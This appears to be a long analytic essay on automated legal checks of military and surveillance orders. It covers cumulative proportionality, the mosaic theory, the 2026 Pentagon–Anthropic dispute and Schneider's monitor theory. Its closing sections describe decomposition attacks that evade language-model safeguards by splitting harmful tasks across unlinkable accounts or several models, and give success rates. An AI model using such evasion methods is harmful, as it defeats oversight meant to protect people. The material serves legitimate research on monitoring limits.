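Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, argue that total harm falls into a gap between the law on whether a state may use force at all and the law of armed conflict. Lawyers often apply the law on the use of force only to the decision to start fighting, and mainly to wars between states. The law of armed conflict requires harm to be compared with gain one attack or operation at a time. A government can therefore answer criticism of a death toll by defending each attack separately, as Israel has done over its operations in Gaza.

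Lubell and Cohen propose a principle under which the overall harm must not outweigh the legitimate strategic aims. It would bind states and armed groups throughout every armed conflict. Political leaders and the high command would be responsible for it, not soldiers or field commanders. The leaders would reassess the balance at their regular wartime meetings and before decisions that change the likely harm, such as authorising cluster munitions or approving a new set of targets.

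They stress that this is different from asking whether the force was necessary. Shooting a driver may be the only way for a police officer to stop him after a traffic offence, but it is still grossly disproportionate. Similarly, a government might have no gentler way to reach its war aim, and the aim might still not justify the harm.

An assessment of the whole war could include harm that is hard to attribute to any single strike. Mental illness, for example, often results from prolonged exposure to war. Lubell and Cohen also mention damage to a country's economy and the effects of refugees on neighbouring states.

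The principle is not established law. Lubell and Cohen describe it as at least *lex ferenda* (law as it ought to be). As evidence of state practice, they cite states that withdrew from wars without winning, including the US from Vietnam and Israel from Lebanon. This is weak evidence of a legal rule, because governments also leave wars when they are losing soldiers or public support.

Another problem is what counts as military advantage. The existing rule excludes political and economic benefits, but Lubell and Cohen would let leaders consider factors such as their own population's morale and the economic cost of the war. A government that believed it was fighting for the country's survival could then claim that survival outweighed almost any number of deaths.

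Judging a campaign as a whole can also excuse an excessive strike, because a commander might defend it as a small part of a successful campaign. Lubell and Cohen rule this out by still requiring each attack to satisfy the existing rule, and their principle would be unsafe without that requirement.

A more modest proposal would change the definition of a military objective. After the 1990–91 Gulf War, critics argued that attacks on legitimate military objectives had done excessive long-term damage to Iraq's infrastructure. The British scholar Françoise Hampson suggested that, if the law needed refining, the definition could require attackers to consider the likely cumulative effect on civilians of attacks on such targets. The NATO committee discussed her idea but applied the existing definition.

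### When harm and advantage simply add up

Arithmetic helps to separate these positions, although no real commander has such numbers. Suppose that harm and advantage can be measured on the same scale, and that a strike is proportionate if its harm *h* is no greater than its advantage *a*. Suppose also that no strike changes the effects of another. If every strike passes, then

*h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ*

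and the campaign passes too. Ten strikes with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 5 total 40 against 50. A thousand of them total 4,000 against 5,000. The number of dead can become appalling without any change in the ratio, so on these assumptions Gillard's objection is correct, and a campaign total never catches anything that a check on each strike would miss.

However, a check on the campaign's total can miss an excessive strike that a check on each strike would catch. If one of the ten strikes has a harm of 12 instead of 4, the total harm is 48, still under the limit of 50. The campaign passes even though that strike did more than twice the harm its advantage could justify.

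#### Strikes that gain less each time

The result can change when strikes affect one another. Suppose an air force attacks a series of repair depots, and each strike does 6 units of harm. The first strike gains 20 units of advantage, and each later one gains half as much as the one before, because the enemy has less left to lose. An order-by-order check that credits every strike with the original 20 would approve them all. A check with up-to-date figures would reject the third strike, which gains only 5. The campaign as a whole would fail only at the seventh strike, when total harm reaches 42 and total advantage is just under 40.

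#### Harm that compounds

Harm can grow in the same way. Gillard points out that, unlike advantage, harm need not be direct. If a strike on a power station stops a water plant and people foreseeably die of disease, those deaths count, even if sanctions prevent repairs, because they still result from the physical effects of the attack. The attacker can give only a little weight to the chance that an aid agency will help.

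Suppose two power lines and a generator keep a hospital running. Both lines and the depot that supplies the generator's fuel are military objectives because enemy forces also use them. Each strike gains 15 units of military advantage, and each unit justifies at most one expected death.

| Target | Expected deaths if everything else still works | Expected deaths after the earlier strikes | Advantage |
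|---|---|---|---|
| First power line | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Second power line | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Fuel depot | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 0 | 42 | 45 |

All three strikes pass an order-by-order check that assumes the power supply is intact. The depot strike fails a check that accounts for the earlier damage, because it causes 40 deaths for an advantage of 15. All three pass when the campaign is judged by its totals, which are 42 deaths and an advantage of 45. If the advantage of each strike were only 10, the campaign would fail that check too, with 42 deaths against a total advantage of 30.

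Existing law already supports using the up-to-date figures. Gillard writes that damage to a water treatment plant counts for more if earlier attacks have damaged others, and that injuries are more likely to kill where hospitals are already overstretched. Attackers must do what is feasible to monitor such changes. A checker might not need a record of past orders to take them into account, because each strike order could come with a current report on the hospital's power supply. But a report written in the morning would not help if two headquarters each cut one power line that night without knowing about the other's order.

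#### What the up-to-date check leaves out

If staff attribute every death and every gain to the strike that adds it, the strikes' figures add up exactly to the campaign's totals. A campaign must then pass a proportionality test whenever each of its strikes passes on those figures, even if earlier strikes make later ones more harmful. When every strike passes but the campaign fails, the strikes' figures must be wrong or incomplete. For example, they may leave out the mental harm caused by months of bombing, or every forecast may be too optimistic.

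Staff may also count the same advantage more than once. Suppose three anti-aircraft sites protect a valley, and aircraft can use the valley only when all three are gone, an advantage worth 30. If each strike has a harm of 6, a check on the first strike alone might refuse it because removing one site gains nothing. That would be a false refusal, since the whole attack has a harm of 18 against an advantage of 30. But if staff credit each strike with the full 30, they could approve three strikes with a harm of 15 each, or 45 in total, for the same advantage of 30. Gillard's requirement to use the same unit for harm and advantage prevents this mistake.

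### Ten doubtful strikes

The legal doubt in *Kupreškić* can also accumulate, separately from the harm. If each of ten strikes has an independent 70 percent chance of being lawful, in the sense that a well-informed court would agree with the commander, the probability that all ten are lawful is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. On average, three would be unlawful. A checker that approved any strike more likely lawful than not would approve all ten.

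This result depends heavily on whether each strike's legality is independent of the others'. All ten strikes might depend on one unsettled question, such as whether a television station is a military objective, which the NATO committee called debatable. They would then be either all lawful or all unlawful, and the chance that all ten are lawful would stay at 70 percent.

Even the 3 percent figure does not show that the campaign's total harm is excessive or which strikes are unlawful, and a court could not use it to convict a commander of a particular attack. It would also be too strict a test for a campaign as large as the one against Iran. If each of 13,000 strikes had a 99 percent chance of being lawful, about 130 would still be unlawful on average. The figure would be better used to trigger a review of the doubtful approvals, starting with any that share a legal assumption.

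### What a checker would have to total

A checker would need different information depending on which legal view its designers adopted:

| Approach | Harm to count | Advantage to count | Information from beyond the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single strike | Direct and foreseeable indirect harm from that strike | Gain from that strike | Present condition of the target and of power, water and hospitals |
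| Attack as a whole | Harm from every strike in the group | The group's gain, counted once | Which strikes depend on one another for their value |
| Grey-area attacks (*Kupreškić*) | Harm from the doubtful strikes | Not specified | How doubtful each approval was, and why |
| Precautions (Gillard) | Predicted and actual harm | None needed to notice repeated errors | Damage reports from earlier strikes |
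| Strategic proportionality (Lubell and Cohen) | All harm so far and all expected harm, including to other countries | Progress towards legitimate strategic aims | Records from every headquarters, and the government's aims |

Assessing the attack as a whole is probably the best legal basis for a checker that looks beyond one strike, since many states have endorsed this approach and Gillard gives a workable test for it. Someone has to tell the checker which strikes rely on one another, and a commander has an incentive to describe the group favourably. Adding a successful strike with few casualties could hide a bad one, so the checker would need a reason for including each strike and should still assess on its own any strike whose gain does not depend on the others.

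Strategic proportionality would be much harder to automate. A checker could keep rough running totals of deaths and damage, but it would also need a judgment of what the war aims are worth, which only political leaders could supply. If the total became excessive, the fault would lie in their decision to continue the campaign, and the next strike order might still pass the check.

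## Surveillance assembled from lawfully obtained data

Lawyers disagree about whether a government can break the law by compiling a record of someone's life from data it obtained lawfully. For a bombing campaign, they agree that the rule of proportionality applies but disagree about how many strikes to assess together. In 2026 the surveillance question became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

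### How ordinary data becomes a record of a life

Suppose a US military intelligence office gives an AI system four orders in a month:

1. Buy a month of phone location data for one American city. The seller has replaced the owners' names with random numbers.
2. Find the building where each phone spends its nights.
3. Match those addresses to a marketing list that gives the residents' names.
4. List the phones that regularly visited three addresses, which happen to be a mosque, a clinic and a union office.

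No single order is for data on anyone's religion or health, but the combined data show the office which named residents probably pray at the mosque, attend the clinic or work with the union.

Removing the names gives little protection, because few people share the same routine. Suppose the data covers a million phones, of which 50 are on a particular block at night and 500 are at a particular office during the working day. If home and workplace were unrelated, we would expect only 50 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.025 phones to match both by chance. Anyone who knows where a person lives and works can therefore almost certainly pick out that person's phone and see everywhere else it went. De Montjoye and colleagues found in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million phone users.

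Combining datasets can reveal information that none of them contains alone. Someone can link a name to the clinic only by matching the location data with the marketing list. The harm from unrelated air strikes, by contrast, is the sum of the harm from each strike.

The same orders could serve a lawful purpose. A security office might buy the same location data, find where the phones are kept overnight and match the addresses to a staff list, so that it can warn soldiers whose homes are easy to find.

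The *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed by the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT in support of Anthropic, argues that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain.

### The mosaic theory

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant for a search. Since the 1960s, courts have mostly decided what counts as a search by asking whether the government intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and they traditionally asked this about each investigative step separately. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court let police follow a car on public roads with a radio beeper because anyone could have watched it drive past.

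The mosaic theory holds that a set of steps can be a search even if no single step is. The name comes from secrecy cases, in which officials argued that they could withhold harmless-looking documents because an enemy might piece them together. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington used the idea against the government. Police had used GPS to track the car of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, for 28 days. The judges gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not settle the case. First, a stranger might see any one trip but has practically no chance of seeing a whole month of them. Second, a month of trips reveals more than each trip does alone, because it shows routines, repeat visits and what a person never does.

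The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the tracker to the car. Five justices went further in concurring opinions. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, thought that long-term GPS tracking was itself a search in most investigations, and that the tracking in this case had become one before the four weeks were up. Sonia Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements in a way that reveals their beliefs and habits.

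*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) turned part of this reasoning into law. Investigators had used a court order, which required less evidence than a warrant, to get 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from a phone company. Under older cases, people lose their expectation of privacy in records they share with a bank or phone company. The Supreme Court voted five to four not to extend that rule to records that traced nearly all of a person's movements. It held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search and left open whether obtaining a shorter period would be.

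In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), another appeals court applied *Carpenter* to planes that photographed most of Baltimore every second in daylight. Each person appeared as a single dot, but the court held 8–7 that police use of the pictures was a search. One reason was that police could identify a dot by following it home or comparing the pictures with street camera footage. This case is the closest of these to the four orders because the judges considered what police could learn by combining sources.

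The ACLU and CDT note that the Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review *United States v. Chatrie*. The case concerns a short period of location data for every phone near a robbery, while *Carpenter* concerned months of data on one man.

### Where the line falls

Critics object that nobody can say when lawful steps become a search. In *Jones*, Antonin Scalia asked why four weeks was surely too long, and what the answer would be for two days of tracking a suspected dealer in stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist. In *Carpenter*, Anthony Kennedy complained in dissent that the majority had not explained why it chose seven days or how to set a threshold for other data, such as browsing history. The law professor Orin Kerr, in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), added that courts would also have to decide which steps to group together, for instance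 whether different surveillance methods count towards the same total. Police need to know the threshold in advance so that they can get a warrant before crossing it.

Courts have treated the theory differently. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts accepted it in principle but found that four licence plate cameras on two bridges recorded too little of a suspect's life to count as a search. A year later the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed police to film the outside of a man's home for 18 months without a warrant, and noted that the Supreme Court had not adopted the theory. The theory's vagueness is a real drawback, but if courts judge each step alone, no amount of tracking counts as a search.

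It is also unclear whether *Carpenter* covers data that the government buys. In that case the government compelled a phone company to hand over its records, whereas data brokers sell theirs willingly. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in January 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for commercial data. The agency kept the location data of phones in the United States in a separate database and had approved searches of that database five times in two and a half years. The *Carpenter* majority also said it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore approve all four orders in good faith, while a lawyer who gives more weight to the reasoning in *Carpenter* might call the combination an unlawful search.

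### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon used Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

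In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its limits and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of the limits but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

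Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some mass domestic surveillance may be legal, but said this was only because the law had not caught up with AI. He wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. The argument resembles the one in *Maynard*, but Amodei used it to defend a contract term, so he did not have to show that a court would accept it.

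On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two statutes.

#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the notices in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had violated the first statute. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

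The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

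The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the ruling turns a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

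Neither lawsuit asked a court to decide whether the government may assemble purchased data on Americans.

#### Who should set the limit

The main argument for the Pentagon is that Congress and the courts should set the limits on surveillance, not an unelected company like Anthropic. The Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to the local station WFMD. A supplier's own limits could also leave commanders unsure whether a tool will be available. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time to seek any exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

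Anthropic's supporters can answer that Parnell's assurance does not settle the matter for purchased data, because the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought such data and considers this lawful. If all mass surveillance were already illegal, a contract banning it would not stop the Pentagon from doing anything lawful. The Pentagon could reply that the ban would still be a burden, because it would have to argue with a supplier about what "mass surveillance" means.

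Anthropic also worried, on technical grounds, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An AI planner could do this without any official deciding on it, for example by adding the match with the marketing list as a useful sub-goal.

### OpenAI's surveillance terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. The original clause, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, allowed use "for all lawful purposes", although OpenAI listed mass domestic surveillance among its red lines. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that the contract simply permitted "all lawful use", according to a news article in the AI Incident Database.

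After public criticism, OpenAI announced new terms on 2 March. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the terms rule out domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially acquired personal data, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it.

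The new clause, as The Decoder quotes it, provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", "consistent with applicable laws". The reference to applicable laws could mean that the contract adds its own limit or that it prohibits only what is already illegal. The word "intentionally" makes the limit depend on purpose, which a single order seldom reveals. If an office bought a whole city's location data to find one foreign agent, the parties to the contract could disagree about whether it had intentionally surveilled the other residents. The term on commercial data is easier to check, because an order can state where its data came from.

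### A rule for the total

A checker set to permit any lawful use would need a record of the four orders and a rule for judging them together. With only the record, it could detect that the orders would put names, home addresses and clinic visits in one file, but it would still approve them if it tested only whether each purchase and query was lawful.

A machine legality check that keeps no record of earlier requests would miss a total that built up gradually. Suppose its rule required a warrant for seven or more days of location data on one person. The check would approve four separate requests for two days each, and the office would have eight days of data without a warrant.

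The designers would have to choose among rules that need different records:

| Rule for the total | What the checker must record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buying data is never a search | The source of each dataset | Approves any amount of purchased data |
| Seven days of location data (*Carpenter*) | Days obtained on each person, by every office | Ignores other kinds of data, and shorter periods may also be searches |
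| The whole picture (*Maynard*) | Every dataset matched to a person, and what the match reveals | No threshold |
| A contract ban on domestic surveillance | Whether the data covers Americans, its source and the purpose | Disputes over words such as "mass" and "intentionally" |

The record needed to apply the second or third rule would itself be sensitive. To count the days of data on each person across several datasets, the checker would have to match phones, addresses and names, which is what the rule is meant to control. A less intrusive design would track only which datasets the office holds and require a review before anyone joins names to locations. In the example, it would stop the sequence at order 3. It would also stop the office that wants to warn its soldiers, so the reviewer would need to check that the second list contains only staff.

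## What a check cannot detect without memory or links between orders

An order-by-order check has a limit that better legal judgment cannot remove. Because it sees only the current order, the same order always gets the same verdict. That leads to a short argument:

1. Suppose that every order in an unlawful operation also occurs, in the same words, in some lawful operation.
2. If the check approves all of these orders, the unlawful operation goes ahead.
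3. If it refuses one of them, it also refuses that order in every lawful operation that needs it.

In Ostrel, the first five orders for the permanent removal match those for the temporary evacuation word for word. The sixth, to demolish damaged houses, is not part of the evacuation, but engineers elsewhere may receive the same order when shelling has made houses dangerous. The argument still covers all six orders because their lawful counterparts can come from different operations.

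A check that refused order 6 would save some houses, but the residents would still be gone. To prevent the transfer, the check would have to refuse something the transfer depends on, such as the buses, but then the evacuation would lose its buses too.

Refusing orders at random does not help. Suppose the check refuses each order with the same probability. To have a 90 percent chance of refusing at least one of the six orders, it must refuse each one about 32 percent of the time. The evacuation shares five of those orders, so the check would also have an 85 percent chance of refusing at least one order in the evacuation.

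Real orders seldom match this exactly, and the argument weakens as the overlap shrinks. Always refusing an order causes one false refusal a year if lawful operations need it once a year, but 999 if they need it 999 times, which would seriously disrupt those operations.

### When a better judge of single orders helps

Suppose an armed force issues 1,000 identical orders for buses in a year, and one of them serves a forcible transfer. Even a perfect check that examines each order alone could only assign each a 0.1 percent chance of serving the transfer. Better knowledge of the Geneva Conventions would not change that estimate, because the orders are identical.

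Better judgment does help when one of the orders is unlawful in itself. If the Ostrel headquarters also ordered military police to shoot residents who refused to board the buses, that order would have no lawful counterpart, and step 1 would fail. Many real atrocities include such orders, so an accurate order-by-order check is still useful.

A revealing detail in an order also helps the checker. If the bus order in the evacuation had named a destination outside the occupied territory, a checker with good legal knowledge should have noticed.

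Computer security has the same problem. Ordinary access control decides whether a user or program may perform each action, without considering the sequence. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may read a confidential document and may also send messages outside the organisation. If it reads the document and then sends a message, it can leak the contents, even though it has permission for each step.

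### Schneider's theorem on monitors that watch and stop

A monitor with memory can catch that leak. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and halt the system before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor can use only what has happened so far, not what the system will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

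One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first state and moves to the second when the system reads a file. If the system then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it. The monitor only has to remember whether a file has been read, but without that memory it would have to prohibit either all sending or all reading.

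Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only rules that meet three conditions. Let *σ* be a history of steps, and let *P(σ)* be true if *σ* complies with the rule.

- The rule judges each history on its own. *P(σ)* cannot depend on what happened in other possible histories.
- If a finite history breaks the rule, every continuation of it does too. The system might stop at any point, so the monitor cannot count on a later step to put things right.
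- Every history that breaks the rule already does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Informally, they say that some identifiable bad thing never happens.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor must also see every relevant step and be able to stop it. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule works only if the monitor's definition of sending covers all of them. Similarly, a checker that reads only written orders would miss orders a company commander gives aloud.

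### Which legal classes fit

A rule that residents may not leave before someone has ordered shelter for them is a safety property. It is breached when the transport company receives its order and the record contains no shelter order. A checker could hold the transport order until the shelter order arrived. It would have to do this even if the headquarters intended to issue the shelter order an hour later.

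The duty to bring people home is harder to enforce. If the duty has no deadline, residents who are still away could always return later, so no finite history proves a breach. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that no user may be denied a resource forever.

If the rule sets a deadline, such as returning residents to their homes within 30 days of the end of the fighting, the checker can identify a violation on day 31. But it cannot prevent one, because it cannot stop time, and halting every order on day 30 would not bring the residents home. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's theory to cover events that a monitor can observe but not prevent.

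Another of Schneider's examples suggests a partial remedy. After a customer pays, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Similarly, once the fighting ended, a checker could refuse further demolition orders in Ostrel until the headquarters ordered the return. A monitor that could insert its own steps could enforce more rules, but here that would mean software issuing orders to troops.

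| Legal class | Rule a checker could enforce | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mass detention (pattern) | After a fixed number of detentions from one group, hold the next for review | The law sets no number, and the policy behind the detentions may stay hidden |
| Enforced disappearance (pattern) | Refuse orders to withhold information about anyone whose detention is on record | Detentions that nobody recorded |
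| Evacuation without shelter (omission) | Refuse to move residents before a shelter order exists | A shelter that exists only on paper |
| Evacuation without return (omission) | With a deadline, report the breach; without one, none | The return itself, which the checker cannot bring about |
| Campaign without a legal basis (authority) | Refuse the first strike until a legal basis is on file | Whether that legal basis is correct |
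| Excessive harm from a group of strikes | Refuse the strike that takes expected harm over a set limit | Errors in the forecasts and in the value given to the advantage |
| Location data under *Carpenter* | Require a warrant before the total for one person reaches seven days | Other kinds of data |
| Genocide, terror, collective punishment (purpose) | None for the purpose itself | The purpose, unless the acts rule out every lawful explanation |

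The rules in the table are simpler than the law, and some are stricter. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a rule it cannot enforce directly by enforcing a stricter one that implies it. The strictest such rule allows nothing. A checker could prohibit any cut to a town's water while civilians remain. That would prevent some cases of starvation, but it would also stop an engineer from shutting off a burst main.

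### Why hidden purpose does not fit

A curfew imposed to search for attackers and one imposed to punish a town can have the same wording and lead to the same patrols and arrests. If they do, no test applied to those orders and actions can approve one curfew and refuse the other. More memory lets the checker test a longer record, but that record does not directly show the commander's reasons.

Schneider's example of a rule that fails the first condition concerns information flow. Whether a program reveals a secret depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show that. Similarly, to judge purpose in Ostrel, one would want to know whether the commander would have brought the residents home if the fighting had ended early.

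A log can still sometimes rule out a lawful purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) describes a physician who takes an X-ray at a hospital and then sends the patient's record to a private practice that he owns. US health privacy law allows him to send the record for treatment, but he might be sending it for profit. In the paper's model, the X-ray alone gives a diagnosis nine times out of ten.

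If the log shows that the physician sent the record even though the X-ray gave a diagnosis, the auditor has found a violation, because a plan aimed only at treatment would not have included that step. If the X-ray was unclear, a physician would have sent the record whether he was interested only in treatment or only in profit, so the auditor cannot tell his motive from the log. The auditor's test resembles the standard for genocidal intent in *Croatia v. Serbia*, which is also not met when there is a believable lawful explanation.

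For Ostrel, a checker would compare the orders with every plan a competent staff might make to evacuate the town temporarily. If none of those plans would send the buses before anyone had arranged shelter, the stated purpose looks false. But the method assumes that people plan rationally, and tired staff officers can overlook steps. The mismatch would therefore be a reason to question the headquarters, not proof of a crime.

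Tschantz and colleagues are not much troubled by the cases they cannot settle, because a physician whose log is consistent with treatment is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is reasonable for a hospital but less reassuring under the law of armed conflict, where the wrong reason can itself make a curfew unlawful.

### Predicting what an AI planner will do

Schneider's theorem does not cover tools that analyse a program before it runs, such as one that examines an AI planner to predict whether it will ever produce an unlawful set of orders. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can make the equivalent prediction for every agent that combines a language model with a general-purpose computer. The prediction is whether the agent will run a given dangerous program or any other program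 that does the same thing. With limits on memory and running time, it becomes possible in principle, but the general problem is still intractable.

These results are about all possible agents. They do not prevent a checker from reading six sub-goals that a planner has already written down, provided the checker has information linking them.

### Memory without linkage

A system can store every order and still be unable to identify which ones belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 preprint) studies this problem in online language model services. Some harmful tasks consist of parts that are each acceptable and that ordinary users also request. If a service could tell which answers end up with the same person, it could refuse the one that completes the task. The paper examines what a service can achieve when it cannot tell.

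The central argument compares two worlds in which a service receives requests A, B and C from three accounts it cannot connect. In the first, one person collects all three answers and completes a harmful task. In the second, three strangers each wanted one answer. The wording, accounts, order and timing are the same in both.

The service receives the same first request in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. Each later request also arrives with the same history, so the decisions match to the end, even if the service has a complete memory and unlimited computing power. If it makes some choices at random, the odds are the same in both worlds. A service that answers all three requests therefore permits the harm in the first world, and one that refuses any of them turns away an innocent user in the second.

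Further analysis of the same requests does not help, because any summaries, risk scores or draft answers the service computed from them would also be the same in both worlds.

A similar problem arises in surveillance. Suppose one intelligence office buys phone locations and another buys a marketing list of names and addresses. If they share their files, they can name the people who visit a particular mosque, which neither office could do alone. A checker that stores both purchase orders cannot determine whether the offices shared their files unless something records the sharing.

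Ostrel's orders are easier to connect because they all concern the same town, but that does not prove they belong to the same operation. The civil affairs team might be registering residents for food aid while the transport company collects buses for its own troops.

### A lower bound on the success of unlawful operations

Sun and colleagues also calculate how many false refusals a given level of protection requires. Suppose that 40 lawful operations each need a bus order that the checker cannot distinguish from the unlawful one, and that every other necessary part of the unlawful operation also has at least 40 lawful counterparts. To be certain of stopping the unlawful bus order, the checker must refuse all 41 bus orders, including the 40 lawful ones.

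Let *D* be the least number of lawful orders that a checker must refuse to stop every unlawful operation, and let *B* be the number it refuses on average. The probability that an unlawful operation succeeds is then at least

*max(0, 1 − B/D)*

In this example *D* = 40. If the armed force tolerates an average of four false refusals, then *B* = 4, and the operation has at least a 1 − 4/40 = 90 percent chance of success. This minimum falls to 50 percent if the force tolerates an average of 20 false refusals, and reaches zero only at 40.

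The unlawful order could be any of the 41, so a checker that stops it with probability *r* must also refuse an average of 40*r* of the 40 lawful ones. The checker makes the fewest false refusals by concentrating on the necessary part with the fewest lawful counterparts. If there are several unlawful operations, *D* is the sum of these smallest counts, one for each operation.

The bound depends on four assumptions:

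- The unlawful operation gets one attempt at each part.
- It has no way to succeed without those parts.
- Each lawful order is the counterpart of only one part of one unlawful operation.
- Given everything the checker can see, the unlawful order is equally likely to be any of the matching ones.

The last assumption is the most important. If lawful orders come from recognisable sources and the unlawful one does not, the checker can refuse the unfamiliar order without refusing many lawful ones. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues examined, an ideal checker stopped every attack while refusing about 0.8 percent of the matching lawful requests. When the source provided no information, it refused 17.5 percent of them.

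Armed forces know who issues their orders, but this may help less than it seems. A headquarters planning a forcible transfer also issues hundreds of ordinary orders, so knowing the issuer helps to link orders but does not show which are suspicious.

The third assumption is somewhat pessimistic, because several kinds of unlawful operation may need buses, and a single refusal could then disrupt more than one of them. When the researchers let the harmful tasks share 80 percent of their parts, stopping all of them meant refusing 13.4 percent of the matching lawful requests, down from 17.5 percent.

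Repeated attempts weaken protection further. In the favourable arrangement, with false refusals limited to 1 percent, the success rate rose from zero with one attempt to 37 percent with two and 92 percent with sixteen. People can also divide the work among different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that such combinations enable misuse even when each model is safe by itself. Franco and Gershenson prove that agents shown to be safe separately can be unsafe together.

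### What the experiments add

To test the theory, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that language models refuse when asked outright. Together, the tasks require 365 separate pieces of functionality. The researchers also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They considered a checker usable if it refused no more than 1 percent of these requests and no more than 0.5 percent of unrelated ones.

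The main evaluation, with one attempt per piece, gave these results:

| Checker | Attacks that succeeded | Matching lawful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best ordinary checker within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect recognition of each piece, with a separate record for each visible identity | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect recognition, with one record for everyone | 0% | 22.3% |
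| Perfect recognition, plus knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last three checkers recognise the pieces equally well but group requests differently. The final one has information that a real service would lack. A checker that keeps a separate record for each identity misses the connections between identities, while one that keeps a single record for everyone treats unrelated users as if they were working together.

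Part of the 22.3 percent also comes from deciding in real time. A planner who could see the whole sequence in advance would have needed to refuse only about 17 percent of the same requests.

Another test measured separately whether eight scoring methods could recognise a request for a relevant piece and whether they could link it to an attack. Five of the methods ranked a request for a relevant piece as riskier than an unrelated request 97 to 99 percent of the time. But when comparing attack requests with lawful requests for the same piece, all eight scored between 49 and 54 percent, about the same as guessing. Several had seemed to do better at first because they were reacting to a standard opening passage that appeared only in the lawful requests, which the researchers then deleted.

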